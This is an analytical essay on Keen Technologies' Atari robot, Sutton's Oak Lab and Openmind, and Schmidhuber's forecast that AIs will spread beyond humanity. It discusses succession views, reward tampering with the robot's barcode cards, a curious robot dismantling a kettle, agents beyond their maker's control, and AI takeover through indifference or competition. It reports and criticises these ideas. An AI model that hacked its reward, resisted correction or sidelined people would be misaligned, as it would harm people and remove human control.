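Carmack doesn't endorse succession in any of these statements. He came closest when Dallas Innovates asked what was wrong with humans doing human tasks. He compared AI to population growth and immigration, and said that progress would accelerate with "welcoming artificial beings into our community". But newcomers can join a community without running it, and in his example people still give the orders: a customer asks for "five Franks today and 10 Amys" and assigns them to jobs.

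This is almost the opposite of Sutton's view that some powerful AIs should be more like citizens than tools. Carmack expects AGI to be conscious, but he didn't discuss whether a Frank could turn down a job. Sutton worked at Keen, but that alone doesn't show that the company's plans are based on his argument for succession.

Carmack called AGI "essentially inevitable" and wanted to hasten it, saying he had always been good at bringing inevitable things forward in time. He did not say who should lead the world afterwards, so on this evidence he is not a successionist. His later comments seem, if anything, more restrained. In a 2025 post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he describes AI tools as a way for the best people to reach greater heights and for small teams to do more. According to the biographical page *John Carmack*, D Magazine headlined a November 2025 interview "John Carmack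 Predicts AI Won't Change the World as Much as People Think".

### Why Keen built a robot

In 2022 Carmack seemed unlikely to build a robot. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that having to work in real time with physical objects was "an enormous handicap", and that he would almost write off anyone who made such work central to their approach. He planned to use virtual worlds, games and video instead.

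Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises Carmack's argument that AI researchers are too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations. A standard Atari simulator waits while the program decides what to do, so a slow program isn't penalised, whereas a real ball keeps moving. In its slides, Keen Technologies calls its Atari-playing robot "kind of a stunt" but also "contact with reality". Atari was a suitable test because researchers already know how well many algorithms play it in simulation. Carmack rejected Minecraft and Pokémon partly because researchers would be tempted to look at the game's internal data.

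The published version works as follows:

1. A small computer called the Atari Devbox runs the game and shows it on a 5-inch screen at 60 frames a second.
2. A webcam films the screen. Square barcodes in the corners tell the software where the picture is.
3. A neural network estimates how much reward would follow each of 18 possible actions. The agent usually picks the best one, and about one time in 64 it picks at random.
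4. Three motors push an ordinary Atari joystick and its fire button, and the Devbox reads the signals from the joystick's wires.
5. Two more barcodes beside the game show whether the agent has just gained or lost reward, and the agent adjusts its weights.

The Devbox is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, running an emulator, although Amii describes the robot as playing a real Atari console. Keen built the Devbox for its barcodes, because getting software to read the score from a picture of the screen was, according to the slides, "surprisingly, the trickiest part" of the project.

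### What delay and noise did

The loop takes about 165 milliseconds from an image appearing on the screen to the joystick responding, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. That is similar to human reaction time. A game running at 60 frames a second advances about ten frames in that time.

Many of the best simulation agents performed poorly when the researchers added a delay, according to Keen's slides, which single out agents that learn to predict the result of the action they have just taken. These agents probably learn a false connection, because the next image shows the effect of something they did ten frames earlier. Temporal-difference learning tolerated the delay better, though the slides give no scores to show by how much. Carmack wanted a general remedy, because programming in a matching delay would work for only one machine.

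Noise in the camera image was less of a problem because the networks tolerated a wide range of distortion. Keen had not yet established, however, whether an agent trained under one kind of lighting would work under another. The joystick caused more trouble because, while moving from one position to another, it could register actions the agent had not chosen. The published agent therefore receives the picture along with a summary of its recent actions that gives less weight to older ones.

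Screws also kept coming loose, plastic gears wore out, and the robot's jerky movements ruined joysticks that people can use for years. Javed and colleagues switched to metal gears and smoother movements, and the robot then ran for weeks without significant wear.

### Results

The agent learned six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and Javed and colleagues repeated each game four or five times with the same settings. The runs took about 145 hours in total and nobody had to intervene. In Pong, their chart shows reward rising from about −0.013 per time step before any learning to about 0.006 after six hours. At 30 steps a second, the agent went from losing by about 23 points a minute to winning by about 11.

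This is decent progress for six hours of learning, but it doesn't show that the robot plays as well as a person. The paper reports average reward over time, which is hard to compare with human scores for whole games. In his slides, Carmack says only that human-level performance "looks feasible".

In the more interesting experiment, the researchers moved trained agents to a second robot of the same design. With learning switched off, the agents did worse in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but consistently missed by a little. When the researchers let agents keep learning on the new robot in Pong and Kangaroo, their play improved. This result comes from only five runs, but it is a clear small example of the case for continual learning, because the agents adapted without anyone having to measure how the two robots differed.

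The two robots behaved differently despite having identical weights, so a test on one would not have fully described the other. This also complicates the argument that frozen weights make safety tests more reliable. An evaluator may need to test each robot body as well as each software version.

Javed and colleagues published the work in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* and released their code and build instructions. Anyone with a 3D printer can build the system for under $1,000. That makes it a useful contribution to research, though the system is far less capable than a toddler.

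In his slides, Carmack also outlines a harder test. An agent would play through a series of perhaps eight games three times, and only its score on the last round would count. It would have to remember old games while learning new ones, without being told which game it was playing. He notes that earlier systems often learned a new game more slowly after learning others, whereas a person with years of gaming experience should start with an advantage.

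### Keen's safety markers

| Marker | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Published policy | None known |
| Safety staff or research | No safety role among the researchers in the 2025 slides; a reflex that protects the robot's motors |
| Outside testing | No safety evaluation known; the robot's code is open to inspection |
| Public commitments | None known on safety; Keen kept its promise to release the robot |
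| Leaders' statements | Carmack doubts fast takeoffs and says he avoids discussions of AI ethics |

The motor reflex is a loop of ordinary code that constantly checks the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the code commands the motor to hold its position and cuts its power for a millisecond. The reflex is outside the neural network, so the agent can't unlearn it, however long it trains. An agent that never stops learning needs safeguards of this kind. The reflex was easy to write, though, because an overloaded motor shows up as a single number, and most harms to people don't.

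### Whether a game-playing robot needs safety measures

Keen's current robot can push a joystick to a few preset positions and press one button, and the worst likely accident is a broken joystick. An outside evaluator would have had almost nothing to test, so the blanks in the table are very little evidence of Keen's attitude to safety.

Keen's forecasts are a better reason for criticism. Carmack gave a 60% chance of signs of life by 2030 and expected the rest to follow once a toddler-level system existed. If he believes this, he should expect that the period between a harmless system and a very consequential one could be short. Even with six people, Keen could write a page stating which abilities would make it stop and call in outsiders with almost no effort. The page would be easier to write before anyone had a valuable prototype to protect.

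The robot could also be useful for safety research. Its reward is a pattern on a screen that the camera films, which makes reward tampering unusually easy to study. If researchers gave the robot an extra arm and left cards with copies of the barcodes within reach, it could hold them up to the camera. Holding up the "+1" card would earn only one reward, because a second barcode has to change before the software counts another. But an agent that learned to swap the cards could collect reward without playing. Researchers could measure how many hours the agent took to discover this, and test whether a fixed reflex or a penalty prevented it. Nothing in the paper or the slides suggests that Keen has tried this experiment.

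### Keen since July 2026

The robot paper appeared in June 2026, and Sutton and Javed left the following month. According to The Next Web, Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in his announcement and said that he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". He gave no sign of a dispute about safety or succession.

Keen's best-known scientist and the lead author of its main paper left on the same day. If nobody else has joined or left since the 2025 slides, four researchers remain: Carmack, Kennickell, Joseph Modayil and Lucas Nestler. Modayil also has a post at Openmind, Sutton's non-profit, which still connects the two groups. Since the departures, Keen has made no widely reported announcement about new staff, new funding or a change to its 2030 target.

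## Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded in 2026

Sutton left Keen because he wanted to rebuild the learning algorithms. In his announcement of 13 July 2026, which BetaKit quotes, he wrote that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in reinforcement learning and "run-time experience", but he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he thinks they need "a thorough reworking" before they can support AI's more ambitious goals. Keen's Atari robot, which learned with a version of Adam and a store of old experiences, used the kind of methods he wanted to get away from.

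Six days later he gave reporters in Shanghai another reason, telling Jin that three good years at a for-profit company had shown him that an independent organisation could focus more closely on its own research. Neither reason concerns safety or succession.

Javed is an equal partner in the science. He wrote the paper on the big world hypothesis and was the lead author of both SwiftTD and the robot paper. He told Sequoia Capital that he had collaborated with Sutton for about six months before either of them thought of a doctorate, and that he applied only once they had enough material for a thesis. In that interview, Javed answered most of the questions about engineering and hiring, and Sutton answered the one about whether humans would become irrelevant. As a founder, Sutton has authority at Oak Lab that he never had at Keen, but he shares it with Javed, who has left the subject of succession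 to him.

It isn't clear where Oak Lab is based. The Decoder places it in Toronto. BetaKit names no city but covered the launch in its Prairies reporting, which would fit Edmonton, where Sutton has his university post. The founders may be working in both cities. Both are in Canada, so the city makes little difference to which national rules apply.

### The first research post

In Oak Lab's first published research, The Next Web reports, Sutton and Javed tested stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, on data in which only some signals are useful for prediction. After each error, SGD adjusts all the weights, including those attached to useless signals, so the network gradually learns the noise.

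Each useless input does little damage, but the damage adds up. Suppose a network has 10,000 useless inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and training has left each with a weight of about 0.01. Together they would typically push the network's prediction off by about 1, because their combined error grows with the square root of their number (0.01 × √10,000 = 1). Sutton's old algorithm IDBD avoids this by shrinking the step sizes of the weights on useless inputs.

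In Sutton and Javed's tests, NetworkIDBD, a new version of IDBD for neural networks, learned the real pattern where SGD did not. This work is part of step two of the Alberta Plan and addresses the main gap that Degris and colleagues identified in 2024, the lack of a practical way to learn step sizes in deep networks. However, the company's blog post about the algorithm doesn't show that it works at the scale of a frontier model.

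### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

Oak Lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. A human brain uses roughly that much power, although Jin quotes Sutton as putting it at 60 watts.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that the target is impossible with current technology, because holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Using them is harder still. If an agent running on 20 watts used every parameter ten times a second, it would have only 2 trillionths of a joule for each use, and reading a single byte from the main memory of a current AI chip takes more than ten times that. IDBD, Sutton's remedy for forgetting, makes the problem worse because it stores three numbers for every parameter instead of one.

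The agent could save energy by using only a small part of its network at each moment. Ordinary computers also waste energy moving data between memory and processor. According to Jin, Sutton hopes for parallel machines that compute where the data is stored.

The founders' estimate of five to ten years depends on computers improving steadily. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that if performance doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 20 watts in 2036 would need 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks that with the right algorithm, such an agent could already run on less than 2,000 watts.

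This arithmetic supports the later date much better than the earlier one. Five years of doubling every 18 months gives only a tenfold improvement, so hitting the target by 2031 would require an agent that could run on 200 watts now. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would improve 32-fold in ten years, and today's agent would have to run on 640 watts. Nobody has demonstrated a trillion-parameter agent of this kind at any wattage, so the estimate depends mostly on algorithms that Oak Lab has yet to develop.

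Javed also explained why a tiny company might succeed before the frontier laboratories do. New methods will perform worse than the old ones at first, he said, and companies that depend on a product can't accept that. This is plausible, and small firms have overtaken large ones this way before. It also means that investors could learn very little from poor results in the first few years, since Javed expects them whether or not the idea is right.

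### Who would control the agents

In their descriptions of Oak Lab's website, BetaKit and The Next Web mention learning from experience, energy use and the absence of stored data, but not safety, the values its agents should have, or who would control them. Short launch articles would probably leave out a page on these topics even if the site had one, so the omission is weak evidence that Oak Lab has no position on them.

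Javed gave the best indication of what the founders have in mind when he complained to Sequoia Capital that Cursor's shared model makes him "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. He said he wants to teach his own version. The owner of such an agent would have much more control than a chatbot user has today. If the agent needed only 20 watts, it could run in the owner's house, and no company could read its data or switch it off remotely.

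The company would also find it harder to fix a dangerous fault. A frontier laboratory can replace a bad model for all its customers in an afternoon, but Oak Lab would have to repair thousands of agents that had each learned different things, possibly on machines it couldn't reach. Sutton expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy go on learning, so a fault one robot had learned could spread to many others before anyone noticed.

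This design is poor evidence that Sutton's views are guiding the work. It would suit his political preference for many independent minds over central control, but customers would want a cheap, private and personal assistant whatever its inventor thought about succession.

### Openmind and "Agent AI"

Sutton stated a more ambitious purpose when he announced the Openmind Research Institute, the non-profit he still works with alongside Oak Lab. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) quotes him describing a longstanding human goal to "create new beings that are as intelligent and powerful as we are now". He wants to build "Agent AI" rather than "Tool AI" such as ChatGPT and the protein-modelling program AlphaFold, which he said are powerful only "when used by a person".

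This is the closest link between Sutton's philosophy and his research organisations. A tool leaves its user in charge, whereas an agent that is powerful by itself might not need a user. Sutton's forecast of succession requires such agents. But he was speaking about Openmind, three years before Oak Lab existed, and "as intelligent and powerful as we are" describes equals rather than successors.

Golob (2023) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* that Openmind would concentrate on the Alberta Plan. Its first funding was $4.8 million from Huawei Canada, according to Academica Group's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*. Canada had restricted the Chinese company's work with universities in 2021, but Huawei could still fund individual researchers. Openmind said that Huawei could not influence its research, and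 both gave up any claim to intellectual property. Huawei gets no exclusive access to the results, because the Openmind Research Institute promises to share them all publicly, but a funder can still affect which research happens by choosing whom to fund.

### The robot kindergarten

Openmind's most visible project is in Beijing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *A Kindergarten for Robots to Debut in Shijingshan* (2026) describes an agreement between Sutton and Tashan Technology, a local touch-sensor company, to build a training ground where robots explore real objects instead of imitating people. The training ground had opened by early September. Tashan's chief executive told The Financial News (2026) that help from the Beijing authorities and the state-owned Shougang Group had made it possible to open 37 days after the plan was announced.

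The main obstacle is that robots break. Sutton told Jin that manufacturers design robots to carry out instructions precisely, so they can't survive long periods of trial and error. Keen had the same problem on a smaller scale when its joystick robot wore out its plastic gears.

Sutton also wants the robots to learn as babies do. A baby works on a small problem it has chosen, gets bored when it stops learning, and moves on. Sutton suggested that an agent could measure its own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward. Schmidhuber has worked on this idea for decades under the name artificial curiosity, which means rewarding an agent for improving its predictions or compression of what it observes.

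A reward for learning would give an agent a goal besides its owner's approval. Suppose a household robot earns 1 point for making tea and up to 3 points an hour for learning something new. Once it has mastered tea, it would earn more by taking the kettle apart to see how it works. Designers could lower the reward for learning, but a robot with very little curiosity would stop exploring, which is the point of sending it to kindergarten. Sutton hopes that a careful upbringing will lead robots to serve society. That depends partly on the balance between these rewards, and he didn't explain to Jin how he would set it.

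### Patents and openness

Sutton told Jin that Oak Lab and Openmind both aim to understand how intelligence works and share that understanding with the world. He thinks technology benefits more people when knowledge spreads further, and that openness about frontier knowledge reduces the risk of misuse. But research is expensive, so Oak Lab will patent some of its core technology in the short term and use the income to pay for more research.

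Patents allow some openness because applicants have to publish how their inventions work, usually within 18 months of filing. Competitors can read the method but can't sell products based on it without permission. But patents normally last 20 years, so one that Oak Lab filed in 2026 would expire in 2046, six years after the median date Sutton gave for human-level AI. To make its patents "short term", Oak Lab would have to give them up early or license them generously.

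Sutton also said that no technical secret stays secret forever, which suggests he may be thinking of trade secrets as well. Keeping trade secrets would conflict with his argument that transparency prevents misuse. A company also decides which methods to keep secret by how much money they could make, so those would not necessarily be the dangerous ones.

His claim about misuse is true of many technologies. Cryptographers trust published ciphers more than secret ones because thousands of outsiders have tried to break the published ones. Outside researchers could test Oak Lab's algorithms for reward hacking or lost safety habits only if they knew what the algorithms were.

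Openness works badly when attackers can use a discovery faster than anyone can defend against it. Instructions for making a virus more contagious would help a terrorist at once, but a vaccine might take a year. Physicists faced this problem in 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the result would have corrected their mistake, though historians disagree about how much it delayed the German programme.

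Sutton can fairly reply that secrecy only delays the spread of knowledge, but a delay can be very useful if people use it to prepare. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program, for example, usually tell its maker first and publish once there is a fix. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a laboratory can always release a withheld result later.

Openness seems right for Oak Lab's present work. IDBD has been public since 1992 and continual backpropagation since 2021, and neither gives a criminal much help. Openness would become riskier if the company succeeded. Today, someone who knows how to build a frontier model still needs a data centre, which stops most people from building one. An agent that learned on 20 watts would remove that barrier, and because it never stopped learning, a new owner could teach it to do things its makers had forbidden. Oak Lab could deal with this by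 publishing its learning rules but deciding separately whether to release each trained agent. Sutton didn't make that distinction in his remarks to Jin.

### Money and staff

In July Sutton told Jin that fundraising was going quite well but that no deal was final. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said he had talked to the firm's partners that day about investing. Sequoia had already backed Keen, so an investment would be unsurprising, but no announcement of one had been widely reported by early December.

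Other new laboratories have disclosed much more. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that Discovery Loop, which he and three colleagues founded in August, had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people. He also said that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Sutton has described Oak Lab only as a for-profit company. Discovery Loop's example shows that a new company can disclose who funds it and what its legal duties are, but it doesn't show that Oak Lab is hiding anything, because Discovery Loop is hiring quickly and gains from publicity.

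Oak Lab is deliberately hiring slowly. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the founders already had most of the first team in mind, and that everyone they hire "has to come to see what we see". Sutton added that they want to be "super aligned", meaning that colleagues should agree on the research programme. A small team works faster if it isn't arguing about the basics. But people who have spent years on the Alberta Plan may also share its optimism about the effects of AI, and a company of ten such people could easily have nobody who asks what might go wrong.

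### Oak Lab's safety markers

| Marker | What Oak Lab has shown |
|---|---|
| Published policy | None mentioned in the founders' interviews or the launch coverage |
| Safety staff or research | None mentioned; research on stable learning might help indirectly |
| Outside testing | None mentioned, and no product to test |
| Public commitments | None mentioned on safety; Sutton says the company will share what it learns, apart from some patents |
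| Leaders' statements | Sutton expects succession, opposes centralised control of AI and dislikes the term "AI safety" |

Little can be concluded from the first four rows, because Oak Lab is less than five months old and a careful company of that age might look the same. The last row is more informative than it was for Keen. Sutton can now help decide what an agent's reward is, whether its owner can restore an earlier version, and what happens when it resists correction. His opinions are relevant to all of these decisions, though there is no public sign that Oak Lab has had to make any of them yet.

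The company's need for customers may conflict with Sutton's philosophy. He has said some powerful AIs should be more like citizens than tools, but he told Sequoia Capital that an intelligent assistant "has to know what you want". People will pay for an assistant that does what they want and that they can reset when it doesn't. If Oak Lab builds an agent Sutton regards as a citizen, he will have to decide whether to sell it.

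## Schmidhuber's forecast of AI spreading beyond humanity

Sutton hopes that people and AIs will live together, but Schmidhuber expects most AIs to leave. His fullest account of this is Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote for a Berlin conference in November 2017. The forecast has four stages:

1. Computing power becomes ten times cheaper every five years. The largest LSTM networks had about a billion connections in 2017, so networks with 100,000 billion, roughly as many as the human cortex, should be fairly cheap by about 2042.
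2. Researchers build an AI as clever as a small animal, then one as clever as a monkey, and human-level AI may follow soon afterwards.
3. Curious AIs that invent their own goals improve themselves until they reach the limits of physics and computation.
4. Robot factories that copy themselves spread through the asteroid belt, then the galaxy, and eventually the rest of the reachable universe.

In Schmidhuber's forecast, AIs would go into space for its resources. Space is hostile to people but suits robots, and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In a Guardian interview quoted by Axios (2017), he said AIs would see little point in getting stuck in "our bit of the biosphere".

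His dates for the later stages vary. In a 2016 talk, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and a colonised galaxy a few million years later, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, though its headline gives the earlier date for the galaxy. In his essay a year later, he allowed only a few hundred thousand years for colonising the galaxy. To reach the far edge, about 75,000 light years away, in that time, the machines would have to average perhaps a quarter of the speed of light, including stops.

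The 2050 date is harder to believe. Going from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings, so if the first one worked in 2040, the number of factories would have to double every three months. In July 2024 Schmidhuber himself told the Chinese outlet Jazzyear that AI still had a long way to go before it could replace plumbers or electricians.

In that interview he explained why self-replication is difficult. A 3D printer can print some of its own parts, but other machines have to mine and refine the raw materials, make the unprintable parts and assemble everything, and people have to supervise and make repairs. He expects that a whole society of machines will eventually do all of this without people. He calls it a new form of life and expects "enormous commercial pressure" to create it, because its owners will become very rich.

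Schmidhuber doesn't think people can keep up with AIs by merging with them. He writes in the essay that some people may upload their minds into computers, but to compete with AIs they would have to change beyond recognition. In Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 article *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, he said people can either become something very different from a human or stay human "for nostalgic reasons" and give up any role as major decision-makers.

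### How he feels about it

Schmidhuber is mostly making a prediction here, but he also accepts the outcome. He writes in the essay that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, but "that's OK." He tells readers not to think of humans as the crown of creation.

He went further in an April 2017 interview, Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. He said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him, and that people "should be delighted" to be part of the process. He added that remaining at the summit of creation might not be desirable. This makes him a much clearer successionist than Sutton.

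Schmidhuber doesn't welcome human extinction. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), the interviewer asked whether humans could die out like the Neanderthals, and he said no. He welcomes a future in which people survive but no longer matter much to what happens elsewhere.

His reason is that AI moves the universe towards higher complexity, a step he compares to the origin of life. Like Sutton's four ages, this orders events without showing that the later ones are better. The value of complexity also depends on how it is defined. If it means the amount of information needed to describe something, random noise has the most, yet Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity gives noise no value. He needs another measure of complexity, and an argument that more of it is good even if people lose their say.

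Schmidhuber's forecast has hardly changed. He told Jazzyear that he has been saying the same things since the 1970s, when his mother called him crazy, and that the only difference is that more people listen. But he now talks more about benefits to people. When Jazzyear asked what awaits children born after 2020, he began with longer, healthier and easier lives before turning to the solar system. According to Media Marketing's report on a talk he gave after ChatGPT appeared, his message was that AI need not mean the end of humanity and may continue the human impulse to explore.

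In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, a technical note from September, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that self-improving software has become practical and that full self-improvement will also require self-improving hardware in the physical world. He is describing the same machines as in the 2017 essay. His tone is drier and more practical now, but that isn't evidence that he has changed his mind.

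### Artificial curiosity

The AIs in Schmidhuber's forecast explore out of curiosity, which he has defined precisely. His 1990 design used two neural networks. One predicted what would happen next, and the other chose actions and was rewarded when the prediction was wrong, which led it to favor actions with surprising results.

The weakness of this design is that noise is always surprising. A robot that came across a television showing static could sit in front of it for ever, earning reward and learning nothing. Later versions therefore reward the robot for improving its predictions, which is the same as finding a shorter description of what it has seen:

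reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose the robot films a swinging pendulum and needs 1,000 bits to store the recording. It then notices that the swing repeats, and a better description takes only 940 bits, so it earns 60. A recording of static takes 1,000 bits before and after, however long the robot studies it, and earns nothing. The pendulum also stops paying once the robot can't shorten its description any further. The robot gets bored and looks for something else. (The count has to include the program that reconstructs the recording, or the robot could cheat by hiding the data in the program.)

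This is an elegant way to make an agent explore without a teacher, and it explains some of what Schmidhuber expects AIs to do. He writes that some will remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". This follows from the formula, because an AI that had learned everything it could about people would earn no more reward for studying them.

Fascination doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that children learn values partly because parents punish them when they burn ants with a lens. A child who does that may well be curious about ants. The reward for compression gives an AI no reason to avoid experiments that hurt people, so somebody would have to add one.

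### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's best-known design for self-improvement is the Gödel machine, which he published in 2003 and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes it as a computer that can rewrite any part of its own program. It works like this:

1. Its designer supplies a starting program and a set of axioms, which are formal statements about the computer, its surroundings and the program itself. The axioms include a utility function, which defines what the machine is trying to achieve.
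2. One part of the program works on the task while another part searches for proofs.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can even replace the searcher.

Suppose a Gödel machine could spend a minute rewriting its own code to save one second on every later task. The rewrite is worthwhile if the machine has more than 60 tasks left. A programmer would guess that it does and go ahead, but the machine has to prove it from its axioms. The proof also has to take into account any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls its changes globally optimal. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof, so the machine never makes a rewrite that would help if no proof of the benefit exists.

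The larger problem is speed. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from around 2011, Schmidhuber suggests starting the machine with a method called HSEARCH. HSEARCH solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best method that provably works, plus a fixed delay. A trillion-year delay would add only 1% to a problem that takes 100 trillion years, but it would also make a one-second problem take a trillion years. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, joking that the only reason not to quit computer science is that many real problems are so small that the delay matters.

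The Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design, and researchers who want working systems have replaced the proof with tests. In 2025 a team from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming problems. Schmidhuber had used evidence instead of proof in the 1990s, in his success-story algorithm, which keeps a change only if the agent earns reward faster afterwards. An agent that earned 2 points an hour before a change would keep it if the rate rose to 3 and undo it if the rate fell to 1.5.

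Even these successors are more limited than the machines in his forecast. Turing Post points out that today's self-improving agents mostly change their own prompts, tools, memory and code. Full recursive self-improvement would change how developers design, train and test the underlying model.

A working Gödel machine could not drift away from its utility function through a careless update, which is an attractive safety property. But if the designer had chosen the wrong function, the machine would pursue that function just as rigorously. Schmidhuber never presented the machine as a solution to this problem. In the email interview he wrote that attempts to make all AIs provably friendly "seem doomed". Once somebody publishes a practical recipe, he argued, users will give their AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and competition for resources will decide which AIs multiply.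 On which values are good, he wrote that "the survivors will define this in hindsight".

One reader agreed with the analysis but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that nobody should publish such a recipe. Another noticed a tension in his answers. Schmidhuber thought it quite likely that, within a few decades, an AI would improve itself to a massively superhuman level in hours or days, yet he also expected many competing AIs. An AI that improved that fast might get so far ahead that it had no competitors. Schmidhuber could reply that the world is large and that software alone can't build factories overnight, but then the takeoff that matters would be slower.

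### Why AIs might leave people alone

Schmidhuber is much more reassuring in his later interviews. He told The Hindu that AIs will be very interested in people at first, as a clue to their own origins, but will eventually care mostly about other AIs, "like frogs are interested in other frogs". People are much smarter than frogs and have no wish to exterminate them. In a 2017 interview with BCG, a consulting firm, he made the same point about ants, saying that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. More recent estimates put the ants' weight at perhaps a fifth of that, though ants are still abundant.

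His critics had already answered this argument. The Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) has a section called "Indifference, Not Malice", which begins with the idea of a robot rebellion driven by resentment. Econlib (2016) sets out the reply more fully, using an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer.

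Schmidhuber partly concedes this in the same answer about frogs, where he said that humans have accidentally exterminated a lot of species. Ants are also an optimistic comparison, because they breed quickly and can live in places that people don't want. Gorillas and rhinos have done far worse. People are more like gorillas and rhinos than ants, since they are large, breed slowly and need a lot of land to feed themselves.

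Schmidhuber also argues that AIs and people will have little to fight about because their goals will differ. He told The Hindu that people should fear those who share their goals, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. But groups with different goals can still conflict if they need the same resources, as when a builder drains a pond where frogs live to make a car park.

Schmidhuber's argument depends on whether AIs would need what people need. His best evidence that they wouldn't is that the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. That figure is correct, and it means an AI civilisation spread across the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

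The difficulty is getting to that stage. The first self-replicating factories would be on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip plants are. If machines occupied 0.01% of the land and their area doubled every year, they would cover all of it in a little over 13 years. They might leave long before that, but they would first have to build the rockets here, with people living beside them throughout.

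Conflict between AIs and humans could continue after the AIs had left Earth. Machines that collected most of the Sun's light in space would shade the Earth unless they left a gap. Schmidhuber's figure implies that the gap would lose them very little light, so even a slight concern for people would be enough reason to leave it, but a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that much.

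His expectation of many diverse AIs further weakens the argument. If there were 1,000 independent groups of AIs, each with a 99.9% chance of leaving the Earth alone, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 37%. Some groups might defend the planet against others, but then human survival would depend on AIs that cared about people and were strong enough to win. He himself says that competition favours AIs whose goals help them get resources and multiply.

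The argument from indifference therefore gives people some hope for the distant future but very little protection during the transition. If Schmidhuber is right about where the resources are, a small amount of alignment research could make people much safer, since AIs would need to care about them only slightly. That is a reason to do the research, which he supports.

### Commercial incentives and good upbringing

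His other main reassurance is that companies have a financial incentive to build AI that is good for humans. In June 2023 he told MLST, a machine-learning podcast, that there is "a tremendous bias towards good AI" because companies make money from products that customers like, and people want longer, healthier and easier lives.

This is a fair description of much of the market today, since a translation program that insulted its users would not sell. But customers pay for what benefits them, which can harm other people, and the customer may not be the user. Schmidhuber complained to Bloomberg Businessweek that most of the profit in AI came from marketing. He also told Jazzyear that nobody should expect corporate aims to match those of science. It is odd that he trusts the same corporations to keep AI aligned with humanity's interests.

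The incentive would also disappear in the future he predicts. Companies have to please customers to get their money and treat workers tolerably to get their labour. A machine civilisation that mined its own materials, repaired its own factories and built its own successors would need neither. Until then, owners who expected to get rich would push to build self-replicating machines, whether or not this was good for everyone else.

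Schmidhuber compares developing AI to raising children. When Jazzyear suggested that AGI might leave no room for trial and error, he answered that this was like refusing to have children because one might become a serial killer. He thinks a friendly, rational and responsible education greatly improves the odds of a good outcome. He told The Hindu that AIs have an advantage over children because researchers can look inside a neural network to find out what went wrong, whereas people often lie.

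The weak point is "afterwards", because an inspection after a car crash can prevent the next one but can't undo a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Unlike an AI, a child also grows up over many years among people of similar strength and can't make a million copies of itself. Schmidhuber admits that parents can't prove or predict that their children will always do the right thing, "especially if they are smarter than the parents". He acknowledged to MLST that with AI, too, there is "no proof that we will be safe forever".

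He often adds that people should be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs. That was reasonable advice about the AI of 2017, and nuclear weapons remain extremely dangerous. But he is comparing them with today's AI, while his critics are worried about the AI that he himself expects within decades. When the email interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered "Low for the next few months", which leaves out the period his critics are worried about.

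### Open letters, pauses and regulation

In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, Schmidhuber explained why he thought the letter would have no significant effect. He had signed letters about AI weapons before, but this one kept referring to a "we" that he said doesn't exist. He wrote that ten people would give ten different opinions about what is good, that governments disagree too, and that each great power will carry on because it fears that another will do so secretly. He added that a moratorium would only hurt Switzerland's competitiveness.

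Schmidhuber was right about the letter's effect. It got a lot of attention, but The Decoder concludes that it didn't change the industry's pace. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he was then chief scientist of NNAISENSE. He mentions this role in the article, and it doesn't make his prediction less accurate.

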